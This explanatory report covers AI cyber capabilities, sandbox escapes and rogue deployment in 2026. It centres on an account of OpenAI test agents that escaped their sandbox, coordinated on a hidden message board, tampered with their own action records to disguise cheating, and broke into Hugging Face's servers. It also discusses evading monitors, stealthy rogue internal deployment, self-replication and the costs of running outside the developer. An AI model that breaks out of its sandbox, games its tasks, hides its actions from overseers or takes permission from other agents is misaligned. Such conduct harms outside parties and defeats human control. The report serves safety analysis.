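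In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence its researchers could find. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). So there was a real jump in exploitation ability, though its size is uncertain.

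The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The model did seem to help sort real flaws from false alarms, because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

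The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was in line with the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. He thought the break from the trend was developers' renewed ability to make models larger, and he agreed that the model had crossed a worrying threshold in cybersecurity. Whether the improvement came from size or a new training method makes little difference to someone running a sandbox.

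### Tests with no planted way in

AISI has since built harder simulated networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run that finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

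This partly settles AISI's doubt from April. The models found attack paths that nobody had put there, so unlike the SandboxEscapeBench scores, this result doesn't depend on planted weaknesses. An agent that leaves its container would next have to get through a network, and Zero Energy tests that step. Zero Energy is still a simulation, and a company whose security team responded in real time could be harder to attack.

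OpenAI has also looked for new flaws in widely used software. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes agents that searched the Linux kernel, confirmed the flaws they found, tried to exploit them and wrote patches. One run, which cost $1.2 million, covered 948 flaws of a type that lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. With the same setup, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166.

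People were already discussing about a third of the Linux kernel flaws in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That leaves more than 600 flaws that people weren't discussing publicly.

Flaws like these matter for escape because all the containers on a machine share its kernel. A well-configured container blocks many of the requests an exploit would need, so some flaws will be out of reach from inside it. But a developer whose sandbox relies on an ordinary Linux container can no longer assume that kernel flaws are too rare or too expensive for an AI to find.

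### Why a test score is not an escape probability

A score on a benchmark of this kind measures how often a model succeeds when it is trying to, usually against a known weakness and with nobody watching. A score of 40% therefore does not mean the model has a 40% chance of escaping from a real sandbox. Siddik likewise warns that such scores do not estimate the likelihood of a real-world incident.

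Real systems usually have more defences. Switching on standard defences removed 71% of Mythos Preview's successes in ExploitGym and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Wang and colleagues also describe a GPT-5.4 exploit against Chrome's engine that stopped working once they restored browsers' normal protections.

Whether an AI can escape also depends on whether its operators notice the attempt. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench did not need stealth, because nobody was monitoring them. Marchand and colleagues count a crashed sandbox as a failure partly because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and get the agent cut off. By that reasoning, each of Mythos Preview's failures would have alerted its operators. An operator might still mistake the crash for an ordinary fault and restart the sandbox. In July, AISI took about three days to notice that its own agents were misbehaving.

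Most of these tests also ran without the filters that companies put around their public models. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to develop an exploit, 88% of them before the agent took any action. Filters therefore protect strongly against ordinary customers who ask for exploits in plain terms, but they don't help when a developer turns them off to test a model or when someone runs a model from downloaded weights.

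Repeated attempts raise the risk of escape only if there is a flaw to exploit. A model that succeeds in 40% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But if there is a 2% chance that a sandbox contains a flaw the model can use, even a thousand attempts cannot raise the chance of escape above 2%, as long as the sandbox and the model stay the same.

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. ExploitGym normally allows one two-hour attempt and provides no specialised hacking tools. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks near the end, whereas Opus 4.6 had stalled at about 15 within the first half hour. SandboxEscapeBench gives no credit for discovering an entirely new type of flaw, which escaping a well-maintained sandbox may require.

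### A threshold that moves with every patch

The escape threshold depends on how secure the software is, so an update can raise it and a new exploit can lower it, even if the AI stays the same.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how much the timing of an update matters. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before most users receive the new version. Anyone can then work out what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new. The researchers gave this task to GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download.

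GLM 5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case, an attacker could have read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Building the test environment and running early trials brought the total above $100,000, so a newcomer could not have started for $1,000.

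The published fixes alone were not enough to break into the newest versions. Firefox's other protections held until the model combined the published flaw with a second one that was not public. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. That patch should make future attacks of this kind harder, even though GLM 5.3 is as capable as before. Similar attempts on Chrome, which also cost around $100,000, all failed.

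The threshold also depends on what other models can do, because defenders can use the best ones first. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, software companies with early access have about half a year to find and fix flaws before anybody can download a similarly skilled model and run it without filters.

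TechSpot (2026) reports that developers now fix nearly 2,000 recorded flaws in each release of the Linux kernel, after several years at roughly 500. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated highly severe, and Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

AI can also fix security flaws. In May 2025, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues) tested agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, and Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three other agents were about equally good at both. Models have since become much better at exploiting flaws, so those two agents' advantage at patching may have shrunk.

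But a patch protects users only after a maintainer has checked that it is correct and breaks nothing else, someone has released it, and the users have installed it. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a programme to help maintainers, OpenAI concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers have more reports to sort through but no more time to do it. So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a newspaper report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He thought this looked like the system working, though he expected the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

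An AI company is in a better position than Firefox's 200 million users, because it controls its own sandboxes and can patch them the day a fix appears. It can also use its current model to search them for flaws. However, a new model may be able to find flaws that no earlier model or person could, and the company has to run that model inside a sandbox before using it to check whether the sandbox is secure.

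## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a new model in this way when the model's agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on the central week and on why the agents acted as they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

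About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without its usual filters against hacking.

### Warning signs in May and June

Agents were already getting around their restrictions during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents stored online, but it had no internet access. One of the few things it could reach was the package mirror, from which it could install software. It tried to get online through the mirror and failed.

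Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't get, and left a note in the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. This took no hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the mirror. But by 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

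An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time. According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, the leaders responsible for handling a later alarm on 5 July still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

In late June, agents being tested on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws, used a newly discovered flaw to make themselves administrators of the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the benchmark and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

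On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the mirror. Responders found an account that the agents had created and signs that they had taken full control of the software. The responders took the mirror offline, blocked the flaw, withdrew the shared login and built a fresh copy, which also erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem three times in six weeks, but nobody had connected what they saw.

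### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The repairs held for about a day. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were online again through the rebuilt mirror. That evening, an agent that had decided its task was impossible started the message board that the attackers would later use. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on it.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, so most never joined the board.

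On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got past them by exploiting the mirror. The same day, agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. Modal's own systems were unharmed.

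The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that exploited an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's data-processing software. The flaw exposed credentials for the company's internal systems. That afternoon, agents used another flaw to run their own commands on one of its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from that server to administrator-level control over several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as one system.

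The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of source code and obtained some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. On 16 July, it announced that an AI system had broken in, but it didn't know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

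Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still at work inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they took control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and got in with key material that the earlier agents had left in the mirror, so ending the earlier runs had not removed the access those runs had gained.

A security alert finally led OpenAI to the problem that day, but the agents kept going while staff investigated:

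- At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity.
- At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
- At 15:59, agents broke out of a container and took full control of the machine underneath.
- At 17:37, responders began to stop the tests.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, which had already found the address of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The company had taken 11 days to notice that its agents were online, counting only from 8 July, and eight days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to notice anything.

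OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew about them. By 23 July, it had shut down every workload that used the experimental model's family, except for one little-used version, which it found and stopped six days later.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board. To check how complete these records were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that sent it. They found the exact action that sent 93 of them, and the likely author of almost all the others. The figures for the board's size are therefore probably close to the truth.

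OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The account of the warning signs in May and the events of 19 July therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded, and they could not run the experimental model themselves.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the outside researchers' report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access, but say they stand by their findings.

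Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a misleading description. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their findings about what individual agents were trying to do are therefore less reliable than their counts.

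### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An agent given an impossible task could not pass honestly, and some agents had enough computing power to keep trying for days. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they reasoned, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and end up on the board. It now trains its models to recognise a broken task and either ask about it or stop.

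Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without exploiting anything, and could have submitted it for full marks. However, some of them had read the paper that describes the benchmark, in which a second AI checks how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version left that check out, but the agents acted as if they had to pass it. They spent days on ways to make their cheating look legitimate, including tampering with the records of their own actions.

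The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise described a theft of the answers to a benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scoring program worked. They had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

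| Reason for joining | Agents that mentioned it | Agents for which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | About 60% |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 | About 30% |

The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and most agents gave both reasons. OpenAI's August summary still calls looking up solutions a main cause of the incident. But the same summary says most agents already had the correct answer, which fits the investigators' version better.

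If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by making sure that no outside company held any. But an agent that wants to know how its work will be judged has a reason to look almost anywhere. Some agents hoped that part of the scoring system ran on Hugging Face's servers. Others had no clear idea how the attack would help but expected to find something useful.

Many agents recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused because they thought it unethical. In the 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

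The agents accepted permission from one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that they could run experiments to help the others.

The agents decided against approaching people, even while they were breaking into a company's servers. One agent found that it could send email from the machine it had taken over, and asked the board about writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. Two weeks later, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a maintainer. An agent's willingness to hack is therefore a poor predictor of its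 willingness to manipulate people, and vice versa.

OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to how it trained the agents. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website did not let it set the time. The agent took full control of its computer, used that control to change the time stamp and received its reward. Searches of the training records showed that such behaviour became more common as a training run went on. Agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, probably because OpenAI had rewarded them for teamwork in other exercises. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this explanation.

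### Other escapes, and a pause in training

Anthropic had reported a smaller escape in April. In a test, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to break out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It reached the open internet through a system meant to connect only to a few approved services, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. Because the model was following instructions, the escape itself shows ability, not a tendency to misbehave. But the model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

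In July, OpenAI disclosed that a model had found a real improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes, the company had told the model to report its results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the contest rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model got around its sandbox's restrictions and submitted its work publicly. This did little harm, but the model had treated a security barrier as an obstacle to finishing its task.

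Intrusions by Anthropic's Claude came to light in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Claude needed no skill to get online, because another company had left its test environment connected to the internet, but it needed some skill to gain access to other people's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said one or more of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

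| Case | Route out | Was the internet meant to be reachable? | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April | An exploit against a restricted connection | Only a few approved services | The researcher, when the email arrived | Details of the exploit on public websites |
| OpenAI's model-training contest, disclosed in July | Getting around the sandbox's restrictions | No | OpenAI, which disclosed it | An unauthorised public submission |
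| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Unknown flaws in the package mirror | No | Hugging Face, within about two days of the break-in; OpenAI, 11 days after its agents got online | Intrusion into 41 servers, with theft of code, credentials and some private data |
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed after July | A connection left open by mistake | No | Anthropic, in a later search of its transcripts | Unauthorised access to other people's systems in at least three cases |
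| UK AI Security Institute, July | None needed | Yes | The institute, after about three days | None found |

In two of these cases, the model announced what it had done, by email or in a public post, and outsiders suffered little harm. In the other three, the operators took days or longer to find out what their agents were doing. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies may have missed others. But a risk estimate based only on escapes that were discovered quickly will probably be too low.

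In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also concluded that Astra, another unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its own policy called for a pause. Its largest planned training run was still on hold after the two weeks.

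### Misconfiguration, or a threshold crossed?

The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the agents had reached the internet "through a poorly configured sandbox". A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login, let staff dismiss an alert, and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the mirror. On 19 July, agents broke out of a container through a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched.

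The tests also ran without the protections in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its filters because they would have hidden how well the models could hack. It had no such reason to leave out its monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't extended them to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

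Transformer, a publication about AI, called the same events "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". It pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had found ways to get around GPT-5.6's filters in general, and that AI companies run models internally without filters.

A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw in the company's servers. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. The attack might well have stopped then, since those seven would have had far fewer others to copy and to ask for permission.

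The misconfigured sandbox also explains only how the agents got out, not how they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Those servers were not part of any test. Hugging Face had a security team, and nobody had weakened the servers for the agents. The exposed credentials let the agents upload files, much as any registered user could, but to go further they had to discover flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about.

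In early July, OpenAI withdrew the login and blocked the known flaw, but agents found another way online within about a day of the tests resuming. This suggests that a few careless settings were not the whole problem. The repairs raised the level of ability needed to escape, but these agents were still above it.

They reached that level as a group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents on the board achieved things together that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Agents passed on credentials, tested one another's discoveries and handed over their notes when their runs were about to end. A developer might test one isolated agent, find it safely below the escape threshold, and then run thousands of copies that can share what they learn.

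The two readings are compatible, because the escape threshold depends on how people actually run the sandbox. Mistakes like OpenAI's are ordinary. The specialists who built SandboxEscapeBench left four unplanned ways out of their own sandbox, and Anthropic's contractor left a connection open. Most such mistakes are harmless with a less capable model, because it never finds them or can't do anything with them. The case that a threshold has been crossed is strongest for Hugging Face, where agents had to find new flaws in two companies' systems, and weakest for how Claude got online in Anthropic's tests.

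Instructions also matter. Agents at the UK AI Security Institute had open internet access, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. Clearer rules might have prevented some of the misconduct there. They would probably have helped less at OpenAI, where agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw and discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

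Slow reactions may be the easiest of OpenAI's failures to correct. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have stopped the agents by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. If they had followed it after the 27 June alert, they would have halted the tests two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

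## What could an AI do after escaping, and would it last?

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stopped within about a day, and the company had locked out the rest by 13 July, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The agents had escaped their sandbox but had not secured anywhere else to run, and nobody has reported that the model itself left OpenAI's computers.

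To last, an escaped AI needs computers to run on and a way to avoid being cut off. To gain power, it must also take control of things that matter to people.

| Stage | Computing power | Money or stolen access | Secrecy or resistance to shutdown | People and machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out | The computers it already runs on | Perhaps a single password | Enough to finish before anyone reacts | One gatekeeper, or nobody |
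| Staying out | Chips for at least one copy, all the time | Rent, or a supply of hacked machines | Months without detection, or more copies than defenders can find | Someone to open accounts and pass identity checks |
| Gaining power | Chips for many copies | A large income, or control of somebody else's budget | Enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down | Laboratories, factories, armed forces or robots |

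An AI could try to keep running on outside machines or hide inside its developer's datacentre. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, as summarised in a review by METR, treated these as separate dangers: "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment".

A cheaper option is to steal access to a paid AI service, which would let an escaped agent start more agents without moving any weights. In March 2026, human attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit (METR, 2026). But agents started this way would run on the AI company's servers and would stop when someone cancelled the key.

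### Agents inside four AI companies

The most thorough study of whether agents could hide inside a developer's computers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. Because METR assessed whole companies rather than single models about to be released, it could include models the public had never seen.

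METR wanted to know whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how much security such a deployment could withstand.

METR gave the agents eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems, and also used results from six benchmarks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

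80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a non-profit that gives careers advice, describes some of the mistakes. Agents often tried to hide messages from a monitoring AI in a simple code that the monitor could read as easily as they could. A METR researcher collected 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell which were which.

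The most likely motive was to finish a task. On one programming task, once it was hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Extra computing resources help with hard tasks, so an agent could have a reason to take them even if it didn't seek power for its own sake. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account it had been given was out of credit, so it found someone online offering a different model for free and used that. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

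To test what opportunities a hostile AI would have, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. He also found that agents could often start computing jobs with an employee's permissions, and that some of those jobs were not monitored. Such a job could run about one copy of an existing frontier model. The weights were better protected, because Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access.

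Rein had an advantage over a real Claude because nobody was reading his notes. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read them. The most capable models could not do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a real Claude would have had to plan its attack where a monitor could read it. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything.

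METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This conclusion is less reassuring if nobody is investigating. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were online, even though they made little effort to hide from people. A clumsy rogue deployment could last that long at a company that is slow to investigate its alerts.

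The study also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth one did. The companies could remove confidential details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

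METR expected agents to become able to run much more robust rogue deployments within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. The later evidence is narrower:

- In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It listed among the report's limitations that these abilities might be stronger than it believed, or might change suddenly as models grew.
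- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that part of the report for METR. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the report itself.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but this was about AI speeding up AI research, not about rogue deployments.

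In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Stealth may not have improved as fast, because it is hard to practise when an agent that gets caught may have no second try. But METR's spring finding describes models that were several generations old by December.

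### Can an AI copy itself?

An AI on outside machines would be harder to stop if it could replicate by copying its weights and scaffolding to another computer and running there. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from AISI, divides replication into four parts: getting resources, getting the weights out, setting up the copy and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families.

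The five models in the original tests posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many of the tasks it requires. They could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves, and get past simple security to copy out model weights. They struggled with the identity checks that financial and other companies run on customers, and with setting up agents that would keep running reliably.

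The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts meets it (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> is about 52%). Repeated failures have no consequences in a developer's test environment, but an escaped agent that fails a bank's identity check nine times will probably attract attention.

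Public scores for newer models are scarce. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks published results, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 68% and had gone 13 months without an update. AISI tested five leading models in the third quarter of 2025 and found several component skills improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported these findings as "fast increases in self-replication capabilities" and omitted that qualification from its opening summary. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), combines five tasks into a single replication score.

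These tests mostly measure the steps separately. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested them together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to break into a server, find its login details, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
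|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model. Their scores therefore show that they could install a model on a hacked server, but not that they could steal their own weights from their developers. The percentages also exclude runs in which a model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. An AI that was trying to copy itself would not refuse, but one that someone had ordered to replicate might.

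Finding the model's files was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64% of its runs. It then handed the copying to a second agent, which found the files in only 26%. Some of those runs then failed during copying or setup.

Air and colleagues also let the copies attack further servers. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction on a computer in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy launching the next attack. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, with one attempt at each server, the model would complete all three copies about once in a thousand tries.

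The experiments left out much of what makes replication hard in practice. Every server had a deliberately easy flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had pointed each copy to its next target. Real servers with enough spare chips are rarer and better guarded, and their owners might notice that the chips were busy. But Mythos Preview, which is newer than any model in the table, was much better at exploiting flaws than its predecessors.

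In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat, in which AI agents obtain resources, multiply and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary of the analysis, METR thought such agents might earn a lot from scams and illicitly acquire many chips. It also thought the authorities probably could not shut down groups of agents that were good at hiding.

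METR nevertheless gave low priority to a separate test for this threat, preferring to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt. Companies have also given autonomous replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from one set of its capability thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether a model can be released. A separate replication test may add little if an AI can carry out any long project by itself. But these decisions may also help explain why current models have so few replication scores.

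### What it costs to keep running

Open-weight models make a good example for a budget because their sizes are public and they are only months behind the best closed models at hacking.

Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion weights. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 122 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues ran it on two Nvidia H100s, specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. This leaves 38 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. A model with a trillion weights would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 chips. Servers often have eight chips, so this estimate assumes 16.

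Rents vary between providers and over time. Assume $3 an hour for each chip, around-the-clock use and no other expenses:

| | One copy | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| 122 billion weights, 2 chips per copy | $144 a day, or about $53,000 a year | $144,000 a day, or about $53 million a year |
| 1 trillion weights, 16 chips per copy | $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year | $1.15 million a day, or about $420 million a year |

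If the rent were $1.50 an hour, every figure would halve. The AI would also need some income for storage, data transfer and accounts that get closed.

Running one copy of the smaller model costs about as much as an ordinary American salary, so an AI that could do one remote job well could support itself. But METR's spring study suggests that this was harder than it sounds. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days and internet access to make as much money as it could, and in four runs it made nothing. The $5,000 would have kept the smaller model running for about 35 days, or the larger one for just over four days.

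Running a thousand copies takes the revenue of a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang. However, one copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, so a thousand agents would need fewer copies. If each copy could serve 20 agents, 50 copies of the smaller model would be enough, at about $2.6 million a year.

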